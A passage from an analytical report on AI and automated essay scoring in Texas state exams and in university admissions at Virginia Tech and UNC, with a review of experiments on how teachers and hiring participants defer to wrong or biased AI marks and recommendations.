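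That is true, but it also limits the state's own evidence, which is largely agreement between the engine and people. Texas has also, in effect, already decided that the human judgement counts, because its rules replace the engine's score with the human one wherever both exist. The opinion also cites Andrew Ho, a Harvard professor who advises Texas on its tests and gave expert testimony for the state. Ho attributed the low scores to a real decline in achievement.

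### What the rescoring figures can show

Menchaca (2026), in *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year*, reports that requests to rescore written answers on the reading exams rose from 2,758 in spring 2024 to 21,620 in 2025 and 64,489 in 2026. In 2026, human scorers raised more than 13,300 scores. The engine had given 58% of the original scores and people the other 42%.

The growth in requests is weak evidence that scoring got worse. Allison Matney, who directs the Texas Center for School Accountability, told Menchaca that more districts had learned about the process from one another and from the press. The first year's figure is also hard to interpret, because Dallas says it alone asked for a review of more than 4,600 answers in 2024, more than the statewide total for reading. The two counts must be measuring different things.

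The engine set 71.8% of all scores in 2024, and reports from 2026 still say that people handle about a quarter. If the engine's scores and people's had been equally likely to rise, about 72% of the raised scores would have been the engine's, but only 58% were. Relative to their numbers, scores given by people were raised about 1.8 times as often as the engine's.

This doesn't show that people score less accurately than the engine, because the state sends them the answers that are hardest to score. The total may also include Spanish tests, which only people score. A fair comparison would use only the answers that districts submitted, and compare the share of the engine's scores that rose with the share of human scores that rose.

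The rule that a rescore cannot lower a score also makes the share of raised scores hard to interpret. Suppose two equally good scorers agree on 60% of essays, and when they differ, the second is as likely to go higher as lower. The second scorer would give 20% of essays a higher score and 20% a lower one, but Texas would record only the increases, even though the original scores were not too low on average. In the 2024 check, two people gave the same score for ideas on 60% to 69% of essays, depending on the grade. In 2026, 21% of rescore requests led to a higher score.

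Districts also pick the tests they think scored too low, or that need only a point or two to reach the next level. A district pays $50 for each test whose score does not change, so it has a reason to leave out weak cases. All this pushes the success rate up. The agency made a similar argument to the superintendent of Alpine, a small district in West Texas where about 37% of 79 submitted tests had gained points.

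The agency's preferred figure, that fewer than 0.5% of all written answers on the reading exams changed score, has the opposite weakness. Districts asked about only about 2% of the 3.2 million tests, and nobody knows how many of the other scores would have risen. The figure also leaves out scores that were too high.

The third-grade results from 2025 are much harder to explain by selection and ordinary disagreement. Dallas submitted about 450 third-grade tests, and 85% came back with higher scores. In nearly 40% of cases, the score rose by at least four points out of 10. Across the state, about 70% of the third-grade tests that districts submitted gained points. In the 2024 random check, by contrast, engine and human scores for ideas differed by two or more points out of six on only 7% of third-grade essays.

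The engine may have misjudged that year's question, or the people who rescored the essays may have been more generous than the original scorers. Some essays may also have wrongly received automatic zeros, which would explain very large increases. The agency can distinguish between these explanations. A random check as large as 2024's would have produced both human and engine scores for about 30,000 third-graders whom no district had selected, and the scoring records would show which essays received automatic zeros.

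### Who gets a person when somebody has to ask

Dallas has requested rescoring on a large scale for three years. About 43% of the answers it submitted in 2024 gained points, as did 35% of the tests it submitted in 2025 and 34% in 2026. At Thomas Jefferson High School, 22 of 59 rescored tests received higher scores in 2025, and seven students moved from failing their English exam to passing it. One could stay in an athletics class with the basketball team. These students benefited whether or not their first scores had been unreasonable.

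Parents can also ask for a rescore, but they have to go through district staff. The school's principal, Ben Jones, said that families there, most of them on low incomes, were unlikely to risk $50 on one. Whether a student gets a rescore therefore depends largely on the district.

Districts sometimes choose which tests to submit for rescoring by means other than reading the essays. KSAT, a San Antonio television station, asked local districts about their requests in 2026. Northside had used a statistical model to find campuses worth submitting, and sent 60 tests from one of them. North East sent none, after deciding that rescoring would not improve its scores or its campus ratings. A student there with a badly misjudged essay might have had a good case for rescoring, even if a corrected score would have done little for the district.

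Arlington, near Dallas, paid more than $170,000 to have 4,300 tests rescored in 2025, according to CBS News Texas' *Dozens of Arlington ISD campuses get improved ratings after appeal to TEA*. The fee is $50 for each unchanged score, which implies that about 900 scores went up, at a cost of roughly $190 each. Six schools gained a letter grade, including one that went from an F to a D. The district had to appeal because a problem at the agency had kept the new scores out of the August ratings. Even without such a problem, if a district asks for rescoring after the window has closed, a higher score counts for the student but not for the school's rating, according to *STAAR and AI*, a guide from ESC Region 13, a regional education service centre.

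Since December 2025, the Texas Education Agency (2026) has automatically rescored the essay of any student whose total is within one point of the next performance level, so nobody has to request it. In Northside, this affected 23% of reading tests in grades three to eight. The automatic rescore is free, which removes much of the advantage of living in a district that can afford to risk money on rescore requests. An official from one district told Menchaca that the district had responded by requesting rescores for students who were two points short.

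Automatic rescoring also applies only to students who just missed a level, so those who just reached one because of a generous score keep it. Pass rates will therefore tend to rise even if the second scorer is no more accurate than the first. For the December 2025 English exams, the agency gave districts a one-off file with the original and new essay scores. If it published such a file for the whole state, including which scores came from the engine, outsiders could check most of the claims about rescoring.

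The agency argues that scoring every essay by hand would take four to five times as many scorers, cost another $15 million to $20 million a year and delay the results. The Texas Tribune reported that the number of temporary scorers fell from about 6,000 in 2023 to fewer than 2,000 in 2024. The Austin Chronicle gives higher numbers, a drop of almost 10,000 from about 15,000, but both reports imply a cut of about two-thirds. The Chronicle puts the net saving at $9.8 million.

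Human scoring of the seven million or so reading answers that the engine scored alone in 2024 would cost the state less than $3 an answer, even at a total of $20 million. A family or district that has to request a human reading can pay $50. The two prices are not strictly comparable, because the $50 charge covers a whole test and presumably exists partly to discourage requests.

The automatic rescore depends on how close a student's total is to a boundary, which has little to do with how likely the engine is to be wrong. If a third-grader's essay deserves 7 out of 10 but the engine confidently gives it a 3, and the student's total is not near a boundary, the essay won't automatically go to a human scorer. A scorer will see it only if the random check picks it, or if an adult reads it, disagrees with the score and requests a rescore they may have to pay for.

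## Virginia Tech: an AI model as second reader of application essays

Virginia Tech is a public university with about 7,000 places for new students each year. Like Texas, it uses software to score essays, but a person still reads every one. Until 2025, a second person also read each essay. A language model has since replaced that second reader.

Applicants write four answers of up to 120 words each, which Virginia Tech uses to judge whether they suit its mission of service. Previously, two people scored each answer from 1 to 12, and a third read it if their scores differed by more than four points. Under the new system, one person and the AI model score each answer, and a second person reads it if the scores differ by more than two points. The university announced the change in July 2025, before applications opened, and said that admissions staff would still make every decision. In an interview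 that College Admissions News' *Humans And AI Collaborate To Review College Admission Essays* reprints, Juan Espinoza, the vice provost in charge of admissions, said that grades, course difficulty and choice of major matter most, and that the essays add something for certain majors.

The university had received a record 57,622 first-year applications in the previous cycle, or about 230,000 answers. *After mass AI college-cheating freakout, many admissions offices are using it* (Gecker, 2025) reports that a person averages two minutes per answer, while the model can read about 250,000 answers in under an hour. Espinoza expected to save at least 8,000 hours. Reading all of that year's answers once would take a person about 7,700 hours, so the estimate seems to leave out the time people spend on answers where they and the model disagree. Every 10% of answers that need a second person would add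 about 770 hours. Most of the time saved is volunteers' time, because the university used to train 200 to 300 faculty and staff each year as second readers.

A research team led by Louis Hickman, a psychologist at the university, spent three years on the model and trained it on the scoring criteria and on essays from the last few admissions cycles. Espinoza said that in the latest year the researchers had shown it to be "as effective as a real person". Virginia Tech's *Updates to 2025-26 undergraduate admissions process* adds that they tested it for accuracy and fairness, but gives no figures. If "effective" means only that the model's scores came close to a reader's, the program at St George's would have passed a similar test.

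Little has been published about the first cycle. In early 2026, the Bulgarian news report *AI чете есета, подпомага за подбора на студенти в САЩ* (Dnes.bg) quoted Espinoza's figure of about 8,000 hours saved so far. This matches the forecast, so it may not be a measurement. *Admissions in the Age of AI* (Espinoza and Pacheco, 2026), a conference session that April, offered lessons from building the system, but its abstract contains no results. The university does not seem to have published how often the human reader and the model disagreed, or what happened when they did.

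### Three answers under the old and new rules

Suppose three applicants describe how they have served other people. To keep the comparison simple, the second reader gives the same score whether it is a person or the model. (All the scores are invented.)

| Answer | Score deserved | First reader | Second reader | Old rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tutoring younger pupils, with the main point in the last sentence | 8 | 3 | 8 | Another person reads it | Another person reads it |
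| Organising a food drive | 8 | 6 | 9 | No further reading | Another person reads it |
| Looking after a grandfather, in plain words | 10 | 5 | 5 | No further reading | No further reading |

The first reader missed the last sentence of the tutoring answer, and both rules catch the mistake. The three-point gap on the food drive is too small to trigger the old rule, so the new rule is an improvement in that case.

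Neither rule helps the third applicant. Both readers took plain writing for shallow thinking, or didn't think of family care as service, and their agreement makes a score of 5 look well supported. Under the old rule, different answers went to different second readers. Some of those 200 to 300 volunteers had presumably looked after a relative, and one of them might have given the answer a 10, which would have brought in a third reader. Now the model is the second reader for every answer, so if it has learned to undervalue answers like this one, it will undervalue all of them.

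Each applicant writes four answers, so if careless scoring makes one score too low, another that is too high may offset it. This gives much less protection to an applicant who is marked down for writing plainly, because that applicant will probably write all four answers plainly.

### Why the model may repeat the readers' mistakes

The mistakes of individual readers have little effect on a model trained on thousands of human scores, because the errors of a tired volunteer and a generous one mostly cancel out. But the model is likely to learn a mistake that most readers make. If they tend to give plain writing two points too few, the model will probably do the same.

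The comparison between person and model cannot detect this kind of error. Let $t$ be the score an answer deserves, $s$ the error that the person and the model share, and $e_h$ and $e_m$ their separate errors. Then

$$h = t + s + e_h, \qquad m = t + s + e_m, \qquad h - m = e_h - e_m.$$

The shared error drops out of the difference, so it cannot trigger another reading however low the university sets the threshold.

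In practice the model will share some of a reader's error and not the rest, and a tighter threshold then helps. Suppose the first reader has scored an answer four points too low. Suppose also that each reader's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of two points. The chance that the answer goes to another person depends on how closely the second reader's errors follow the first's:

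| Correlation between the two readers' errors | Gap must exceed four | Gap must exceed two |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (unrelated) | 40% | 77% |
| 0.5 | 7% | 39% |
| 0.8 | Under 1% | 8% |

If two people make unrelated errors, the old rule catches 40% of these mistakes. A model whose errors correlate with the reader's at 0.5 would catch only 7% under the old threshold, but 39% under the new one. At a correlation of 0.8, even the new threshold would catch far fewer than 40%. People with the same training also share errors, so the old system probably caught fewer than 40% too, and the new one may well be better overall. Nobody outside the university can tell, because it has not published the correlation between the model's errors and the reader's, which is hard to measure without knowing what score each answer deserved.

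The table also shows that retraining the model each year to match readers more closely could make it a worse check on them. Fewer answers will need a second person, and the system will look more accurate. Some of that improvement may be real, but some may come from the model learning more of the readers' shared mistakes.

Suspicion of AI writing could be one such mistake. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) describes an experiment in which five admissions officers at one university read up to 100 essays each, half of them written by AI. They rated each essay's quality and how likely it was that AI had written it. Most could tell AI essays from human ones, though imperfectly. If readers mark down essays that sound artificial, their scores combine a judgement of the answer with a guess about who wrote it. A model trained on those scores could learn to penalise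 the style, even when applicants wrote the essays themselves. Virginia Tech's model was trained on recent admissions cycles, when many applicants already had access to ChatGPT.

### Whether the reader sees the model's score first

The university's public descriptions don't make clear whether readers can see the model's score before giving their own. They describe the model as confirming the human score, which suggests that the person scores first. According to the Bulgarian report, the two score each answer at the same time. But the model can score a whole year's answers in an hour, so its scores could be on the screen before most readers start scoring. Neither account establishes that the software hides them.

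Suppose a reader would have given an answer 5 and the model gives it 9. If the reader scores it without seeing the 9, the four-point gap sends the answer to a second person. But if the reader sees the 9 first and settles on 7, the gap is only two points and nobody else reads it. The record then shows fair agreement, although the model's score influenced the reader's. Such anchoring would undo the benefit of a tighter threshold. It would also lower the disagreement rate, which the university might take as a good sign.

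It also matters for the second person. Someone who knows that the scores are 5 and 9 can easily settle on 7 without much thought, whereas someone who sees only the answer gives a new opinion. The university could settle the question for outsiders by saying that the software locks the person's score before it reveals the model's, and by keeping a record of when each score was entered and displayed.

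It is also unclear how Virginia Tech combines the two scores. If the human score stands whenever the gap is two points or less, the model only flags larger disagreements. If the university averages the scores, a 6 from the person and an 8 from the model become a 7, which no person gave. University spokesperson Mark Owczarski says in WSLS's *VT to incorporate AI in its admissions process* (2025) that scoring is done "by people and people alone". That is accurate only under the first arrangement, and even then the model's score determines which answers get a second human reading.

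### What the second human reading was good for

If the old system averaged its two human scores, it reduced random error by about 30% compared with a single reading, as long as the readers' errors were unrelated. A system that keeps one human score and uses the model only to flag answers loses that benefit on every answer the model does not flag. A system that averages the human and model scores may keep most of the benefit, but the model then determines half the score.

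The old system also produced about 230,000 pairs of human scores a year, from which the university could see how often two people disagreed. That rate is the natural benchmark for the model. Now a second person reads an answer only when the first person and the model disagree, and those answers are a poor guide to how often two people would disagree on the rest. Texas deals with this problem by sending a random sample of answers to people. If Virginia Tech had a second person read a random 5% of its answers, or about 11,500, it would take around 380 hours, a small part of the time the university expects to save.

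With such a sample, a few figures would let outsiders check most of what the university claims:

- How often the person and the model differ by each number of points, and how often two people do on the same answers.
- Which of the two the second person sided with after a large gap.
- How often the model scored higher than the person and how often lower, for each group of applicants.

Equal disagreement rates can hide unequal treatment, so the direction of the gap matters. Suppose the model and the reader differ by more than two points on 10% of answers from city schools and 10% from rural schools. If the model gives the higher score in the city cases and the lower score in the rural ones, it favours city applicants despite the equal rates. Income would also be worth checking. Shimabukuro describes a study from Cornell and Carnegie Mellon in which applicants with fee waivers were more likely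 than richer ones to use AI for their essays. A model that had learned to penalise the style of AI-assisted essays would therefore disadvantage them more.

These figures would still not reveal errors that human readers and the model share, because they all compare human scores with the model's. To look for shared errors, the university could ask a panel to discuss a few hundred answers at length, including some on which everyone had agreed, and compare the panel's scores with the originals. The panel might make the same errors, but it would have more than two minutes for each answer.

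### North Carolina's scoring engine

The University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill (UNC) had used software to score essays since 2019, but most applicants learned of it in January 2025 from the student newspaper. The Daily Tar Heel's *UNC uses AI in admissions review process, documents show how* (2025) drew on the admissions office's guidelines for readers. The software, Project Essay Grade, gave essays a score from one to four based on features such as vocabulary, grammar, sentence structure and length. It is an older, feature-based engine, and people judged the content of the essays.

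The Daily Tar Heel's *Documents reveal UNC admissions has used AI to review grammar and writing* (2025) describes how the company Measurement Incorporated built UNC's essay-scoring model. In a 2018 pilot, the company rescored essays that UNC staff had already scored, and UNC supplied its strongest evaluators' scores for training. Using those scores should have kept out some careless errors, though the best evaluators can also share a preference. After a second pilot in 2019, the university approved a model that it was still using in early 2025. By then many applicants could use a chatbot to correct their grammar, which hardly any could do when the model was trained.

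Human readers had a different role at UNC than at Virginia Tech. They saw the AI score on screen beside the applicant's test results and grades, and could override it. The university said the score helped reviewers to "validate their scoring", according to The Daily Tar Heel's *UNC confirms admissions essays are reviewed by Durham-based company's technology* (2025). No rule sent an essay to another reader when the human and AI scores disagreed.

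Rachelle Feldman, the vice provost for enrolment, said that the software did not screen anyone out and doubted that a decision would ever rest on its score alone. That is believable, but the score could still affect close decisions. In January 2023 the office needed to change more than 1,300 provisional decisions to meet its targets, including moving 700 state residents from admission to the waiting list or rejection. Readers were told in presentations to pay attention to the automatic essay score, along with extracurricular activities and personal qualities, when they chose whom to move. A one-point difference on the four-point scale could have determined which of two otherwise similar applicants was moved.

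UNC has since dropped the scoring. A spokesperson said that applicants' widespread use of AI writing tools had made the ratings less useful (CNN, *As students rely on AI in college applications, admissions offices scramble*, 2026). Duke's staff still read essays, but the university stopped giving them numerical scores, whether from people or software, because of AI and paid consultants (The Duke Chronicle, 2024).

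Virginia Tech is less exposed to this problem, since its readers look for evidence of service and not for good grammar. But a chatbot can also invent that evidence, such as a food drive, in 120 words. If the person and the model both give the essay a 10, the rule treats the score as confirmed. Caltech tries to check authorship directly for applicants who submit research projects. The Los Angeles Times' *AI is scoring college essays and conducting interviews* (2026) reports that an AI voice questions these applicants on video about their work, and that faculty and admissions officers then watch the recording.

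### What applicants objected to and what they were told

Students at Virginia Tech told WSLS that an application is personal and that a person should read it even if this takes time. The university can fairly answer that a person still does. Its other argument, that the model never gets tired or grumpy, is weaker than it sounds because a model that undervalues family care will do so in every essay. Meredith Broussard, a professor at New York University, objects in the Bulgarian report that scoring with AI rewards predictable writing. Volunteers working from a rubric may reward it too, and one way to check is to compare the spread of their scores on unusual answers with the spread of the model's.

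Keeping human readers is possible but not cheap. The University of Michigan pays $500,000 a year for 125 to 150 part-time readers, according to Higher Ed Dive's *3 admissions experts on why they require — or nixed — supplemental essays*. It receives more than 115,000 applications, so the readers cost about $4 per application. UNC budgeted at most $53,000 for its software in 2024–25.

Using AI to write an essay differs from using it to score one, because an essay is supposed to be evidence about the applicant and a score is not. Many students still see a double standard when colleges restrict the first and do the second. Their complaint is stronger when it is about candour. Colleges ask applicants to certify that their work is their own, but for five admissions cycles UNC did not clearly explain to applicants how software scored that work. Anika Singh, who had just won a place, told The Daily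 Tar Heel that she wished the university had been more open, though she thought the tool could be useful if UNC used it fairly. The newspaper's editorial *The admissions process is compromised by AI and the Board of Trustees* (2025) was angrier, but it confused the scoring engine with a separate tool that summarises documents. It would be unreasonable to expect applicants to tell the two apart, since the university declined to explain how its tool worked.

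UNC first told the newspaper that it had no legal obligation to read essays, although it also said that staff read all three from each applicant. After the criticism, it changed its admissions website to say that AI programs "provide data points" about essays and transcripts and that trained people evaluate every application. The new wording gives applicants more information than they had before, but it does not mention the scale from one to four or that the score might count when the office revised its decisions.

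Other universities now announce their use of AI in advance, with varying detail. Higher Ed Dive's *Syracuse University adds AI review to undergraduate admissions* reports that Syracuse will have AI review transcripts first and write a short summary of each application. Syracuse did not immediately answer a question about which software it uses. Virginia Tech's notice is better than most because it gives the scale, the threshold and the lead researcher's name, but it does not tell applicants what score the model gave their essays.

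At UNC, Aidan Hunt and Owen Fay each learned that a computer had scored their essays when they asked to see their admissions files after enrolling. Federal privacy law gives enrolled students the right to see these files, but it doesn't give that right to applicants the university rejected, who have more reason to question a score.

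## Two experiments: do people correct a wrong or biased recommendation?

Readers at North Carolina had the software's score on the screen beside the rest of an applicant's file, and Virginia Tech has not made clear whether its readers see the model's score before giving their own. How much this matters depends on what people do with a mark or recommendation they have seen. Two large experiments tested this. In one, teachers saw a plainly wrong mark, and in the other, people saw recommendations that favoured job applicants of one race.

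### Anchoring and automation bias

One way to measure anchoring, the pull of a number already seen, is to compare the final mark with the mark the person would have given alone:

$$\text{final mark} = (1 - w) \times \text{own mark} + w \times \text{suggested mark}.$$

If a teacher would have given an answer 8, sees a suggested 5 and settles on 7, then $w$ is one-third.

Moving halfway towards a suggestion ($w = 1/2$) is sensible when the marker and the source of the suggestion are equally accurate and make unrelated errors, because the average of their marks is more accurate than either mark. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment in which medical professionals worked on pathology tasks with AI help, uses roughly this benchmark. Participants moved more than halfway towards the AI's predictions, and further under time pressure. More experienced participants relied on the AI less. Anchoring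 does harm when the person has good evidence that the suggestion is wrong, or when an institution treats the final mark as an independent check on the suggestion that influenced it.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own check would have shown it to be wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes it as relying too much on automated output while discounting information that contradicts it, and notes that its strength varies with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result. A colleague's mark can also pull a teacher's judgement towards it, so to test whether people defer more to machines, researchers have to show them the same mark and change only whether it is said to come from a machine or a person.

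People can also make the opposite mistake, known as algorithm aversion, and reject good advice because it comes from a machine. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which people lost trust in an algorithm after seeing it make an error, even when it was more accurate overall than people.

### Greek teachers and a wrong mark out of ten

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) ran an online survey of 1,339 working teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw one student's exercise in a subject they taught, with a list that marked each of its five parts right or wrong. They also saw a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. About half read that a colleague had given this mark, and the rest read that an algorithm had.

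The suggestion was always wrong. In the harsh version, the student had four parts right and deserved 8. In the lenient version, the student had one part right and deserved 2. Each teacher then entered the mark they thought the work should get, and the researchers calculated what they call the grading fairness gap:

$$\text{gap} = |\text{teacher's mark} - \text{fair mark}|.$$

For the student with four parts right, a teacher who counts the ticks and gives 8 has a gap of 0. One who raises the 5 to 7 has a gap of 1, and one who leaves it at 5 has a gap of 3.

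| Suggested mark | Average gap, colleague's mark | Average gap, algorithm's mark | Estimated effect of the AI label | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.384 | 1.584 | 0.300 (p = 0.003) | 0.104 to 0.496 |
| Too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.930 | 1.813 | −0.108 (p = 0.685) | −0.627 to 0.412 |

So teachers left more of a harsh error in place when they thought an algorithm had made it. The plain averages differ by 0.200, and the estimate rises to 0.300 after adjusting for factors such as the teachers' subject, county, age and experience. The study's headline figure of a 22% larger gap uses the adjusted estimate, while the plain averages give 14%.

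For lenient errors, the researchers detected no effect of the AI label, but the interval is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one in the harsh version. An analysis of both versions together gives better evidence that the direction of the error matters, because the label's effect differed significantly between the two.

The label explains only a small part of the teachers' error. When they thought a colleague had given the harsh mark, they still missed the fair mark by 1.384 on average, nearly half the distance between 5 and 8, even though they only had to count four ticks. They did worse with the lenient mark, whether they thought it came from a colleague or an algorithm. Goulas and colleagues write that scepticism led teachers to "fully close the gap" when an algorithm was too generous, but their table shows an average gap of 1.8.

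An average gap of 1.4 could arise if 46% of teachers left the 5 alone and everyone else gave 8, or if nearly everyone gave between 6 and 7. In the first case many teachers weren't checking, and in the second they checked but stayed too close to the number they had seen. The researchers have released the anonymised data, so others can find out which is closer to the truth.

Together, the two versions resemble the Cambridge study, where the models gave middling marks to strong and weak essays alike. Here a strong piece of work and a weak one both got a suggested mark of 5, although they deserved marks six points apart. If every teacher's mark lay between the suggestion and the fair mark, teachers who reviewed the algorithm's marks gave an average of about 6.4 to the strong work and 3.8 to the weak work. They would then have restored 2.6 of the missing six points.

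The experiment had no group of teachers who saw the exercise without a suggested mark, so it cannot show how much of the gap was due to anchoring. Some teachers may have thought that a student with one part right deserved 3 or 4 for trying, or that the five parts should not count equally. The main result held when the researchers moved the fair mark up or down by one, which partly addresses this problem. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2025), in *How Context Shapes Teachers' Use of AI Grading*, registered a trial that includes the missing group. They hoped to recruit 1,500 teachers and compare marking with no suggestion, with an AI mark, and with an AI mark plus a one-sentence reason. They do not seem to have published results.

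The plan changed somewhat between registration and publication. In the public part of their registration, *Understanding teacher perceptions of AI grading recommendations*, Goulas and Megalokonomou (2024) planned for 600 participants and meant to measure how close teachers stayed to the suggested mark, not how far they were from the fair one. The change of measure matters little, because the two distances add up to 3 for any mark between 5 and 8. But the public plan divides teachers only by who had supposedly given the mark and does not mention harsh and lenient errors. The difference found between those errors therefore needs to be replicated before anyone designs a marking system around it.

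### Why teachers deferred, and which teachers

After marking, the teachers rated the colleague or algorithm on ability, responsibility, fairness, good intent and how well they understood its reasoning. Goulas and colleagues then used mediation analysis to estimate how much of the label's effect on the gap each opinion explained. This method multiplies the label's effect on an opinion by the strength of that opinion's link to the gap. In the harsh version, perceived ability accounted for 0.218 of the 0.300 effect, or 73%, and perceived responsibility for 0.143, or nearly half. The two shares add up to more than the whole effect because teachers who rated the grader highly on one quality tended to rate it highly on the other.

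The researchers argue that a strict algorithm looks competent, so teachers let its mark stand. In the lenient version, they argue, teachers thought less of the algorithm on all five counts and corrected it more readily.

The explanation for the harsh version is hard to reconcile with the teachers' ratings. Goulas and colleagues report that teachers rated the algorithm's ability below a colleague's in both versions. If so, and if teachers who thought more highly of the grader left more of the error in place, then perceived ability should have made the gap smaller under the AI label. Their estimate has the opposite sign, which they interpret as the AI label raising perceived ability. Megalokonomou said in an interview with Dolan (2026, *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*) that teachers had rated AI as less competent and still deferred to it more. The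 timing of the ratings is also a problem, because a teacher who had just left a 5 unchanged had a reason to rate whoever gave it as competent.

The effect of the AI label on harsh errors was clear among teachers under 51 (0.463), those with a postgraduate degree (0.442), humanities teachers (0.533) and those who called themselves good with technology (0.486). It was small and not statistically significant among older teachers, science and mathematics teachers, and those with less education or less confidence with technology. The researchers caution that some of the differences between groups could be due to chance.

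The subgroup estimates measure how much worse each group of teachers did with an algorithm's mark than with a colleague's, so they don't show which group challenged the algorithm least. Younger teachers could show a large difference because they were unusually good at correcting colleagues, while older teachers could show a small one because they left the same errors in place whoever had made them. Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans* nonetheless describes the younger, more educated and more confident teachers as the least likely to challenge a harsh AI mark.

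The whole survey took a median of 7.2 minutes. Teachers marked one exercise after seeing the suggestion, no real student was affected, and the reward was a €0.50 donation to charity. A teacher who knows the student and may have to explain the mark to a parent would probably take more care. But in real marking, a busy teacher has no list of which parts are right, and a wrong mark for an essay is much harder to spot. The experiment is therefore better evidence of whether people will overrule a mark they can see is wrong than of how many errors they would find in a pile of real scripts.

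### Choosing between equally qualified applicants

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, studied a kind of error that a list of ticks would not reveal. They recruited 528 people online in the United States, asked them to choose job applicants for interview, and analysed 1,526 of these choices. In each scenario, a participant read a job description and five CVs and had four minutes to pick three applicants.

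Two of the applicants were White men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men. The fifth had experience for a different job and was included to check that participants were paying attention. The researchers had ChatGPT write the work histories, had other people rate them, and used the four most similar for each job. They indicated race through names and through membership of student and heritage groups. Anyone who rejected the unqualified applicant had to choose either two White men and one non-White man or the reverse, and the researchers recorded which they chose.

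The researchers simulated the AI recommendations. For moderate bias, they copied the rates at which three real language models had favoured White applicants, or reversed those rates. For severe bias, the simulated AI recommended both applicants from one group and neither from the other.

| Recommendations | Share favouring White applicants, high-status jobs | Participants' choices favouring them | Share favouring White applicants, low-status jobs | Participants' choices favouring them |
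|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | – | 41% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% | 50% | 54% |
| Moderately pro-White | 74% | 75% | 77% | 70% |
| Moderately anti-White | 26% | 25% | 24% | 23% |
| Only White applicants | 100% | 90% | 100% | 85% |
| No White applicants | 0% | 9% | 0% | 14% |

People chose White and other applicants at fairly similar rates when they had no AI or when its recommendations were balanced. When the recommendations for high-status jobs were severely biased, about 90% of people's choices favoured the same group as the AI. Roughly half would have favoured that group anyway, so the recommendations must have changed at least four in five of the remaining choices.

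With moderate bias, the participants' rates were close to the AI's. Wilson and colleagues take this as a sign that people followed the recommendations very closely. That is likely, but two sets of choices can have similar overall rates and still differ in many individual cases.

Participants could reasonably follow the advice, because the four serious applicants were designed to be about equally good and a minute with each CV gave little reason to prefer one to another. The experiment shows that when applicants are this close, a human decision-maker can pass on almost all of an AI's bias without choosing anyone unsuitable. It does not show whether people would choose a clearly worse applicant on an AI's recommendation, because the AI never recommended the unqualified one.

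Participants also had little chance to notice the bias, because they saw at most one screen of each kind, and a single screen recommending two White applicants could be a coincidence. A person working through hundreds of files might notice that the software kept favouring one group, or might come to rely on it.

### Bias training and opinions of the advice

Some participants took an implicit association test before choosing applicants, and others took it afterwards. The test measures how quickly people sort words and pictures when, for example, White faces and high-status words share a key. Employers sometimes use such tests in training on unconscious bias. Wilson and colleagues report that taking the test first could lead to a 13% increase in the choice of applicants who went against the stereotype for the job.

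This result only weakly supports using the test as a safeguard. The order of the tasks changed how participants treated high-status and low-status jobs overall, but no comparison between particular groups was statistically significant. The result also concerns which applicants participants chose, not whether they became better at resisting biased advice. Participants' test scores did not help predict their choices.

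Just over half of the participants rated the advice as good, the highest of three options, and about half said it was moderately important to their decisions. Those who thought the advice was poor still changed their choices. For high-status jobs, they were about 45 percentage points less likely to favour White applicants when the AI recommended only non-White applicants than when they had no AI.

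Among people who said the recommendations were unimportant, severe bias moved choices by only 4 points on average when it matched common stereotypes, but by 49 when it contradicted them. They may have recognised the familiar kind of bias and resisted it. These results come from an exploratory analysis of small groups, so they are a better reason to run another experiment than a basis for training admissions staff. They do suggest that asking reviewers whether the software influenced them is a poor way to find out.

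### From hiring to admissions

The hiring task is much like a first read of applications. Participants had about a minute for each serious CV. A Virginia Tech reader spends about two minutes on each short answer, and reviewers at the University of Texas at Austin spent about four on each file that GRADE had rated very high or low. Selective universities also have many applicants who are hard to choose between, and a recommendation influences those decisions most. The physicist at Maryland was right to worry that a low rating would colour a reader's opinion.

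Admissions differs from this experiment in important ways. The participants mostly had little or no experience of hiring, and they had to choose from a small group on one screen. Admissions readers get training, usually score applicants one at a time, and may have to defend a decision to a committee. Wilson and colleagues suggest testing systems that give scores instead of recommendations. An admissions office can also hide names, which would have removed some of the clues to race in this experiment but not the heritage groups.

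A university therefore should not assume that its readers will follow software 90% of the time. But having a human reader is not evidence that bias in the software has no effect. To show that, the university would need to compare decisions made with and without the software's advice.

A registered trial, *Teacher Biases and AI* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Tajali, 2026), should give more direct evidence about schools. The plan was for 3,000 teachers to mark real handwritten work with randomly assigned student names. A third would work without AI, a third with an ordinary chatbot, and a third with an assistant designed to give either fair or harsh guidance. The trial was due to end in July 2026, and its results do not appear to have been published. It could show whether AI help narrows or widens any gap in marks between names, which neither of the larger experiments can.

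### When people overrule good advice

People who never deferred to software would make other mistakes. In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 47 trained tutors and 48 members of the public recruited online to judge whether tutors had praised students effectively, for instance by mentioning the student's effort instead of just saying "good job". Participants judged sets of 20 replies, sometimes with a verdict from GPT-4 and sometimes with its written reasons as well. The researchers arranged for the AI to be right on 16 of every 20.

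| | Tutors alone | Tutors with AI verdict and reasons | Public alone | Public with AI verdict and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong when the AI was right | 25% | 16% | 22% | 12% |
| Wrong when the AI was wrong | 52% | 75% | 54% | 80% |
| Correct overall | 70% | 73% | 71% | 75% |

Across the study, people with AI did better than people alone, but still scored below the 80% that the AI achieved alone. When they saw only the AI's verdict, tutors misjudged 21% of the replies that the AI had judged correctly, compared with 13% for the public. The tutors' scepticism helped somewhat when the verdict was wrong, as they then misjudged 66% of replies, compared with 76% for the public.

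Whether the advice helps depends on how often it is right. For tutors, the verdict and reasons prevented about 9.5 errors per 100 replies that the AI got right and caused about 23.4 per 100 that it got wrong. If $a$ is the AI's accuracy and these rates stay the same, the two effects balance when

$$9.5\,a = 23.4\,(1-a), \qquad a \approx 0.71.$$

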